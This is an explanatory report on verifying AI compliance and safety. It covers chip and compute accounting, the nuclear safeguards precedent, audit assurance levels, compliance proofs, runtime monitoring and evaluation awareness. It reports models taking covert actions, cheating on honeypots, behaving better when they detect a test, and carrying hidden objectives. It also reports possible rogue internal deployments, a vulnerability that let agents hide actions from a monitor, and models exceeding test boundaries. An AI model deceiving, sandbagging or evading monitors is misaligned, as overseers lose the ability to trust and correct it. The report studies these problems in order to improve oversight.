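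For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast, he estimates about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. His estimate dates from 2023 and covers only chips that save their weights. By then, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of them without the necessary features. He would also have to exempt some other chips, such as those that run climate models.

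### Accounting for every chip-hour

Accounting starts from the total. Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre would register what each chip did, let a verifier confirm the register, and then argue that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Take a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of this. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site performs

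100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the verifier can confirm 97 percent of the work, the remaining 3 percent is about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. By Shavit's figures, that is enough to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, about 30 times, and nearly enough for the hidden run in his example. The account supports the claim that the site hosted no secret run of 10²⁵ operations in that quarter, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. If 3 percent of the work remains unexplained in each of four quarters, the total is nearly 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

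The 40 percent utilisation figure matters even more than the 3 percent of operations left unexplained. If the owner's engineers secretly achieve 45 percent, the site performs an extra 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations each quarter that the account omits, four times the unexplained remainder. Baker and colleagues would compare the account with physical measurements such as power consumption, but they list estimating the best utilisation a given workload could reach as an open problem.

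The number of chips may also be wrong. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because new training methods may let many small sites train a model together. Tracking is feasible because the most advanced chips are made in only a few places. Smuggled or secretly made chips would still be missing from the total, and even careful checks of the declared chips would not reveal them.

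### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have worked with the same division between declared and undeclared activity for half a century. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons report their nuclear material to the IAEA. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that each facility lists the type, quantity, form and location of its material, and that the agency compares the lists with its own measurements to see whether anything is missing.

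The agency also relies on sampling. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect a large theft from a few of them, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection. It looks for losses large enough for a bomb, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, although critics consider that figure too high. A limit on computing power would need a similar threshold, and would raise similar arguments about where to set it.

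This part of the system has worked well. Baker found no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead. Iraq came close to succeeding with a programme in buildings next to those that inspectors visited, and the agency learned of it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Under the original safeguards, the agency also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. Those safeguards gave it few means of looking for such sites, in part because the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report them.

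After 1991, the agency began to use powers it had left unused, such as taking environmental samples. From the late 1990s, many states also accepted Additional Protocols, which oblige them to declare more kinds of sites and let inspectors visit many more places, often at 24 hours' notice. Baker knows of no major failure since then where these protocols apply. But he also knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapon while under such a protocol, so the evidence is limited. Inspectors detected uranium particles at three undeclared sites there. For 2021, the agency had still not finished its assessment of possible undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement.

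AI inspectors would start with less evidence and less authority than nuclear inspectors. They could count declared chips much as the IAEA counts containers, but unlike nuclear work, a finished computation leaves no particles on the walls for inspectors to sample, and a chip without Shavit's snapshots may hold no trace of last month's work. Krawec rates compulsory hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now because no international body has the power to demand them.

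### How soon could states do this?

Three reports on international agreements estimate when such checks could be ready.

| | Harack and colleagues (Oxford, 2025) | Baker and colleagues (RAND, 2025) | Scher and Thiergart (MIRI, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rules on computation in data centres** | Not verifiable today; verifiable after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner | Verifiable eventually, after significant progress on open research problems | Many agreements likely verifiable even at short notice, given political will and access for inspectors |
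| **Monitoring devices outside the chip** | Perhaps only several months to design, build and install | Likely open to circumvention until research advances substantially | One version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips |
| **Security features in the chip** | Existing ones could spread quickly; new ones need several years | Unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges | Existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state |
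| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Quick to set up, but not reliable enough to carry an agreement alone | Available soonest, with unclear effectiveness | Likely to be effective, with strong precedents |

The estimates for external devices differ less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues estimate how long it would take to build a device with a narrow purpose, and acknowledge many open questions about using such devices at scale. Baker and colleagues estimate when the devices could withstand a state determined to cheat. Both may be right, in which case the hardware would exist for years before rivals had reason to rely on it.

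There is more disagreement about how far verification can rely on people. Baker and colleagues hold that a full whistleblower programme could in principle be enough to verify compliance, whereas Harack and colleagues would use personnel mainly to support other methods. Whether whistleblowers would be enough depends on how many insiders a violation requires and how loyal they are, which will differ between a large company and a military laboratory.

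The three reports have overlapping authors, so where they agree, they are not three independent opinions. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and the RAND reports. Baker and colleagues drew on existing literature, their own analysis and 18 interviews, while Scher and Thiergart drew on literature and discussions with experts. The dates are therefore informed judgements about technology that, for the most part, nobody has yet built or attacked.

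Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the near term, mainly because they would accept intrusive inspections in place of missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but only in data centres that a state has declared and agreed to open.

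## Can it be shown that conduct complied with a rule?

Genuine and complete records establish what happened, but an auditor must still apply the rule to decide whether the conduct complied. The payment of $9,200 on 3 March may satisfy the company's spending limit and still break its policy on suppliers. How firmly an auditor can establish compliance with each rule depends on what applying it requires. A program can check some rules by itself, but others depend on a fact outside the company's records or require a judgement on which honest people differ.

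### A limit, a licence and a reasonable test

The spending limit is easy to apply. Once the company has settled a few definitions, such as whether the amount includes tax, a program can check every invoice. Anyone who runs it on the same records gets the same answer, so people can only dispute whether the records are right.

Suppose another rule says the agent may pay for electrical work only if the electrician holds a valid licence. The agent looks up each electrician in the licensing board's online register. The board suspends a licence on 2 March but doesn't update the register until 5 March. On 3 March the agent finds the licence listed as valid and pays the electrician. This breaks the rule, even though the agent did the look-up correctly. A dated attestation from the board would prove what the register contained that day, but it would contain the same error. The company could change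 the rule to require a valid entry in the register at the time of payment. A program can check compliance with that version, but the company will then sometimes pay an electrician whose licence has been suspended.

Finally, suppose the company must test the agent "reasonably" before it changes the model behind it. It runs the new model on 500 sample invoices, none containing hidden instructions to the agent. One auditor may find this reasonable for a firm that mostly buys office furniture, while another objects that hidden instructions are a well-known form of attack. They agree on all the facts, so more evidence won't settle the disagreement, and someone with authority has to decide. The company could replace "reasonably" with "on at least 500 invoices", which a program can check, but 500 copies of one easy invoice would then pass. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow audit scope can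 likewise let a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance.

OpenAI now faces such a dispute. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it failed to "adequately secure and monitor" its testing, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. Investigators have established much of what the agents did in July, but transcripts can't show how much security would have been adequate. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This reply is partly about what standard should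 apply, since people often judge what is reasonable by what competitors do.

### Proving compliance without opening the books

If a program can determine whether an action complied with the rule, the company may be able to prove compliance to an outsider without revealing its private records. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a proof to each important action before anyone carries it out. The company's bank, for instance, could refuse any payment order without a valid proof that it meets the spending rule.

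The method turns each condition in the rule into a number that is zero if the condition holds and positive if it doesn't. For example, the condition that two values are equal becomes the square of their difference. To require both of two conditions, one adds their numbers, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero. To require at least one, one multiplies them.

Applied to the purchasing agent, let r be 0 if the amount is at most $10,000 and 1 if it is higher. Let p be 1 if a manager has approved the invoice and 0 if not. The rule "at most $10,000, or approved" becomes

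r × (p − 1)² = 0

An invoice for $9,200 without approval gives 0 × 1 = 0, so it complies. One for $18,000 without approval gives 1 × 1 = 1, a violation, and with approval it gives 1 × 0 = 0. If the company also requires the payee's account number b to match the number b′ on the purchase order, it adds a term:

r × (p − 1)² + (b − b′)² = 0

The agent then produces a short cryptographic proof that it holds private data that satisfies the equation. In this example, the amount and the payee's account would be public, while the purchase order and the manager's approval could stay private. Gabbay's certificate combines this proof with the action itself, the public data, an identifier for the exact version of the policy, and details of the approved proof system.

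These proofs are related to the zero-knowledge proofs of a model's computation, but the bank doesn't need to know which model wrote the order. An equation about one payment involves a handful of numbers instead of billions of weights, so proving it should take far less computation. Gabbay lists measuring how much it takes as future work. The scheme was still a proposal in June 2026, with an implementation under way.

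A missing certificate does not prove a violation. In one of Gabbay's examples, the agent must show that 2² = 4 by supplying each step of the multiplication. If it supplies only the last line, the check fails, even though that line is true. Similarly, a payment may comply with the rule while the agent lacks the evidence to prove it.

A valid certificate shows compliance only with the rule as written. If the equation is applied to each order separately, two $9,000 orders for the same $18,000 invoice would each receive a certificate. The company could rewrite the rule to add up all orders for an invoice, but if the agent leaves the first order out of its private data, the total stays under the limit and the proof still succeeds, so the bank would have to supply the list of earlier orders. Gabbay acknowledges that a certificate does not prove that the policy was wise or that the program that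 translated it into equations was free of errors.

The inputs may also be false. In the equation above, the agent supplies the value p = 1, so it could invent an approval. To prevent this, the rule has to require the manager's digital signature on the invoice or, in the electrician's case, the licensing board's signature on a dated register entry. The bank then relies on the people who sign, and a manager deceived by a forged invoice will sign a genuine approval. For the testing rule, a certificate could prove at most that a named auditor signed an opinion calling the tests reasonable.

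### Can a system without a specification be unsafe?

For an AI system as a whole, there may be no rule to apply. Manheim argues in an online essay, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, that verification requires a standard the product could fail to meet. A metal rod, for example, is rated to carry a given load for a given time within a given temperature range. Engineers can test this, and the same rod may pass for one use and fail for another. Language models have no comparable statement of what they must and must not do, or of where they should not be used. Testers can check a model for known failures, but have no standard by which to pass or fail it. Manheim concludes that verifying the safety of such a model is meaningless, and that a company that releases one without stating its safe uses has released an unsafe model.

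Readers of the essay raised several good objections. A rod that meets a standard would be just as strong if nobody had written the standard. There is no standard for grizzly bears, yet people can talk sensibly about when a bear is dangerous. If skilled testers try to make a model do harm and fail, that is some evidence that harm is unlikely, even without an agreed pass mark. And if "safe" meant only "meets the standard", nobody could ask whether the standard was good enough. The essay also claims more than its argument supports, because if the lack of a standard prevents anyone from verifying that a model is safe, it also prevents anyone from finding that the model is unsafe.

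In reply, Manheim accepts that things can be safe or unsafe without anyone knowing it, and makes a narrower claim. If nobody can say what it would mean for a system to be unsafe in a specific way, nobody can claim that it is safe in that way. The objections don't defeat this version, because it is about what people may claim rather than how systems behave. It is also much less demanding, because a developer can satisfy it for one property at a time.

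Developers have begun to define violations precisely enough to count them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint project with the evaluation group Apollo Research, studies the risk that models secretly pursue aims of their own. It defines a "covert action" as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. OpenAI trained its o3 model to read and reason about a written specification against scheming before acting, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. For the smaller o4-mini, it fell from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent.

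The models could fail this test and sometimes did, so the claim that they rarely take covert actions meets Manheim's narrower demand. This doesn't establish that the models are safe, because the definition of covert action leaves out harms that involve no concealment. Applying the definition also requires someone to judge whether an omission was deliberate. OpenAI reports that rare but serious failures remained, and that the models may have behaved better because they recognised they were being tested.

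### What an auditor of an AI company would examine

Companies make many such claims at once, about their internal procedures as well as their models. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify these claims and also evaluate the company against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They concede that no accepted criteria are yet detailed enough for this, which is the problem Manheim describes, but for a whole company. Several of them also work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the research group Transluce.

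Auditors would examine models and the software around them, computing hardware and how the company uses it, and governance, such as who approves a release and how staff respond to incidents. An accurate audit of only one of these areas can still give a wrong picture of the company. A firm may guard its public product well while the greater risk lies in an internal model, as in the Hugging Face attack. An audited model may also become more dangerous when the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Good safeguards on a public service are little use if thieves can copy the model's weights and run them elsewhere.

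How much auditors can conclude depends on their access. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and roughly estimate what each would cost.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1:** limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
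| **AAL-2:** moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; staff in several departments | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3:** high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
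| **AAL-4:** very high, or "treaty-grade" | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware attestation; tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered AAL-1 achievable in January 2026 and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They think that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The date for AAL-4 looks optimistic, because AAL-4 relies on much the same methods as an international agreement on computing, for which Harack and colleagues (2025) allowed about five years of serious effort. Harack is an author of both papers.

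Under the proposal, a finding would lapse or be downgraded after a material change, such as a new model version or different safety settings, or at the end of a stated validity period, which would vary in length. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review the company again after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. For the purchasing agent, a finding might hold until the company changes the model or the gateway's settings, or for six months, whichever comes first. Nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material. If every small update voided a finding, auditors would have to repeat their work constantly, but under a looser rule a finding could remain valid after the system no longer matched the one they examined.

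Who pays auditors may matter as much as what access they have. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, criticises a related plan for government-licensed auditors by comparing them with credit-rating agencies before the crash of 2008. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Brundage and colleagues share the concern and want auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also urge progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit.

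### What auditors concluded in 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the closest thing so far to an audit of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. The finding covers 16 February to 16 March, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

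METR did not claim to have held the companies to account. Each company could redact its private information, and could withdraw without public notice until it approved that information's release. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's usual arrangement. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve what METR published.

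METR and Redwood Research conducted a smaller but deeper review of one safeguard, OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher, and the two had access to internal code and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public. Outsiders know that the system had flaws in July, but they must rely on OpenAI's account of its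 state since then.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not encourage models to work against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Complete records could in principle settle the claim about internal use, which concerns the past, but not the claim about detection, which also covers reasoning that no model has yet produced.

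OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The company answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo's work resembles AAL-2 in its length and documents, but that level also calls for interviews across the company.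 Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with staff whom the company has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the terms differ widely between the four assessors, which will make their conclusions hard to compare once their reports come out.

### Following every rule and still doing harm

Suppose an auditor verifies that the purchasing agent complied with every rule for a whole year. In December the agent received unusually many invoices, all genuine and correctly approved, and paid each on the day it arrived. The company then had no money for wages. Nobody had written a rule about when to pay, because the clerk who used to do the job would have known to wait.

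Safety rules can also create hazards. Companies test a model's hacking ability before release to find out how dangerous it is, and testers sometimes lower its safeguards to see what it can do. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of such tests. A rule that requires these tests will make such incidents more likely unless it also sets conditions for containing the models, and whoever writes those conditions has to anticipate how a more capable model might escape.

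A company can add a rule after each failure, but the next failure may take a form nobody has listed. Broad duties, such as a duty to monitor "adequately", can cover harms their drafters never imagined, so the California suit can cover a kind of attack that no earlier rule described. But a developer cannot prove beforehand that it complies with such a duty, and may learn what "adequate" meant only from a court, after the harm.

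## Why does a clean record not settle what a system will do next?

Suppose an auditor has verified that the purchasing agent's records for last year are genuine and complete, that the approved software ran throughout, and that in 20,000 payments the agent never paid an invoice above $10,000 without a manager's approval. This does not prove that the agent will never make such a payment, however good the record is. Part of the reason is logical and applies to any system that keeps running. The rest concerns how AI systems and their surroundings change and how models behave under test.

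### What a finite record can confirm

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of all runs that have it. A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens, for example that the agent never makes an unapproved payment. If a run violates it, there is an identifiable moment after which nothing can repair the violation. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, and β for a continuation. P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

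σ violates P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢ followed by any β violates P

A liveness property stipulates that some good thing eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually answers every invoice. In this case no finite beginning is past repair, because the answer may still come tomorrow. P is a liveness property if, for every finite beginning α,

there is a β such that α followed by β satisfies P

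"Safety" is a technical term here, and a dangerous system can satisfy many safety properties, such as "the agent never sends an email on a Sunday". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property, though either may be trivial. For instance, the rule "pay every approved invoice and nothing else" forbids some payments (safety) and requires others (liveness).

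An auditor has only a trace, the finite sequence of events so far. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) define three verdicts for a monitor, a program that checks a trace against a property. The monitor should report "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the trace would satisfy the property, "violated" if none would, and "inconclusive" otherwise. They argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would mislead its users, who also need to know when a violation may still occur.

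After 20,000 clean payments, the agent's next payment could be another clean one or an unapproved one for $18,000. The verdict on the "never" rule is therefore still inconclusive, as it was before the first payment. A single unapproved payment would permanently change the verdict to "violated", but no number of clean payments would change it to "satisfied".

An end date makes a claim about future behaviour checkable. "The agent makes no unapproved payment before 1 January" is inconclusive on 30 December because the agent could still make one. On 1 January a clean trace confirms the claim, but by then the claim is about the past. An event can also serve as the end point. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a program in which nothing bad may happen before a start-up function runs. If nothing bad has happened by the time the function runs, the property is satisfied regardless of what follows.

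| Claim about the purchasing agent | Can a trace refute it? | Can a trace confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| It never makes an unapproved payment | Yes, with one such payment | No |
| It makes no unapproved payment before 1 January | Yes, with one such payment | Yes, on 1 January |
| It eventually answers every invoice | No, because an answer may still come | No, because another invoice may arrive |
| It answers every invoice within 30 days | Yes, when one goes unanswered for 30 days | No |
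| It answers every invoice received in March by 30 April | Yes, after 30 April | Yes, by 30 April at the latest |
| It makes no payment until a manager has approved its list of suppliers | Yes, with one earlier payment | Yes, once the approval comes first |

A clean record is still useful, even though it is inconclusive. As long as next year's invoices resemble last year's, 20,000 clean payments are good evidence that unapproved payments will be rare, and statisticians can estimate how rare.

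Knowledge of how a system works can sometimes establish what its record cannot. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, defines a monitor's verdict relative to what the observer can see and a model of what the system can do. The monitor can then ignore future behaviour that the system cannot produce. If money can leave only through a gateway that blocks any single unapproved order above $10,000, the monitor can confirm on the first day that no such order will ever go out. This confirmation rests on the model of the gateway rather than the clean record, so it no longer holds if someone changes the gateway.

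### What changes after the record ends

The agent itself may change. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that keep learning after their owners put them to work. Such a robot stores memories, turns some into habits, and adds skills it lacked when its owner approved it. ASPIRE, a system from Nvidia, writes new skills from records of its own attempts, which raised its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks from 4 to 31 percent with no human involved. A test done before it added those skills describes an earlier version of the system.

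A supplier can also replace the model behind an unchanged product name. Qin and colleagues know of no documented robotics incident of this kind, but note that providers retire and replace models on their own schedules. The model behind a purchasing agent could be replaced in the same way if a provider hosts it. The company using the agent could re-test it regularly, but would only notice a replacement that behaves differently on those tests. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, a set of tests on rule-following could not distinguish two frontier models. They conclude that an agent's authority should depend on fixed limits outside the model instead of on its track record. They disclose that they have built such a system and so have a stake in the argument.

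The agent's work may change while the agent stays the same. The company might start buying abroad and receive invoices in new languages and currencies. The clean record can itself lead to changes. After a good year, the company may raise the spending limit to $50,000 and have managers look at fewer payments. Last year's record would then come from a period when the agent had less authority and closer supervision than it has now.

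Other people adapt as well. Fraudsters may learn what the limit is and start billing just below it. If none of them tried this last year, the 20,000 clean payments are no evidence of how the agent would respond.

### Models that recognise a test

Companies try to anticipate such changes by testing agents in invented situations. This works only if the agent behaves in a test as it would in real use, and many models can tell the difference, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its alignment and often understood their precise purpose.

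A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers look for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, and found that evaluation awareness rises with size along a power law, so each doubling in size multiplies it by the same factor. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, with a score above 0.7. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.7 is modest, and it shows only that the model's internal state differs between the two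 kinds of prompt, not that the difference affects what the model does.

Other experiments measure behaviour directly. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes a study in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside some value, such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. Averaged over 32 values, the gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. The wording of the rule varied with the value, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the value from the effect of the wording.

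Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, though most people worry about the reverse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November. They compared how six models handled warnings in a safety test and in similar real cases from anonymised logs of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, but also in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

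How a model interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. When it correctly classified the test as being about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. When it classified the test as being about resisting malicious instructions planted in the text, the rate was 22.8 percent, presumably because it treated the warnings as a trick. Test cases were only approximately matched with real ones, and correct classifications may have been more common in easier cases.

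System cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's tests, show that models are becoming more aware of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings of the model's internals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card hardly estimates whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, which readers need to know to interpret the audit. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's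 *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

A small experiment suggests that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 behaves better when told it is being tested, so a clean test record may not show what it will do elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34 percent of runs on a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut. When the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

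Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most of peralice's other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. It may therefore have done well in the honeypots partly because it could spot them. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The added sentence might also have worked as an ordinary hint about what the user cared about.

Given these results, auditors cannot correct test scores by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. Test scores understated good behaviour in the Codex comparison and may overstate it for Fable 5.2, and the size of the difference varies between models and tasks. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a new generation of models may recognise a test setting as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous one, and that models can detect even simulations built from real conversations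 when simulated tools give inconsistent replies.

### Can behaviour show that nothing is hidden?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applies this problem to regulation. A model that conceals a hidden objective throughout testing produces the same record as a model without one, so test results cannot show that the objective is absent. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often enough for narrower claims, for example that a model has a certain ability or that its error rates differ little between groups of people. They object to using the same tests to support claims that a model has no hidden objectives or will not deceive its users.

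Some researchers call a safety claim "fragile" if independent parties cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of a kind that cannot support the claim. A fragile claim can still be true. For example, the claim that an agent has no hidden aims is fragile if the evidence for it is 500 well-handled invoices. Even if anyone can repeat that test and get the same result, handling invoices well does not show that the agent has no hidden aims.

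The argument holds completely only for a model that conceals its objective perfectly. Suppose an auditor thinks that there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden objective, and that the tests would expose it 80 percent of the time if it existed. After a clean result, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2 percent

If the model would never slip, the 80 percent becomes zero and the chance stays at 10 percent. So behavioural tests can provide evidence about hidden objectives, but the strength of that evidence depends on an unknown detection rate. There is reason to expect that rate to fall as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

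Seth and Sankarapu then look for this weakness in 21 laws, standards and voluntary codes. For each, they compare the model access its evidence requires with the access outside evaluators routinely get, and call the difference the "audit gap". Their scale has five levels of access: queries alone, documents, partial access to the internals, full access, and inspection by the state. They rate a law, standard or code green if evaluators can already check its claims, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access is not in use at scale.

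No entry is green throughout. Singapore's AI Verify, which is mostly limited to properties that tests can measure, comes closest with a mixture of green and amber. Sixteen others are amber, and one, a UN resolution, has no rating. The three red entries are the EU AI Act's articles on human oversight and conformity assessment, California's SB-53, and its vetoed predecessor, SB-1047.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the argument behind them. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four entries against the legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They also list the same level of access for SB-53 and the EU Act's article on the riskiest general-purpose models, yet rate one red and the other amber, a difference their definition does not explain. They acknowledge that the table mixes description with judgement.

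### What a look inside the model adds

Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers support some claims with evidence from inside the model, which an independent verifier would reproduce on secure hardware and publish whatever the outcome. For a claim that a model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, they would want three things:

- a probe that recognises such requests from the model's internal state, with a score of at least 0.95
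- an experiment showing that refusals drop sharply when someone disables or replaces particular internal components
- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training

They consider the simpler parts feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet the full procedure for the largest ones.

Seth and Sankarapu's proposal does not cover the claims that prompted it. Their trial is limited to claims that the verifier can decide on a set of test cases, such as whether the model refuses certain requests, which excludes "the model has no hidden objective". They consider the strongest objection to be that internal evidence might be just as fragile as behavioural evidence while looking more scientific. A developer could also train a model to give good probe readings without making it any safer. Seth and Sankarapu reply that agreement between independent methods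 is more convincing than any one of them, and that if the methods fail, governments should demand narrower claims.

Internal audits have had some success. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a hidden objective into a model and other teams tried to find it. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with tools for reading the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. The difference in data makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed. Such exercises are still useful for estimating the unknown detection rate, though a planted objective may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

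Probes can also detect deception as it happens. Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Those rates are impressive on a balanced test, but where deception is rare, most alarms would be false. If 100 of a million responses are deceptive, the probe catches at least 95 of them but also flags about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Several studies found that sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, performed worse than simple probes.

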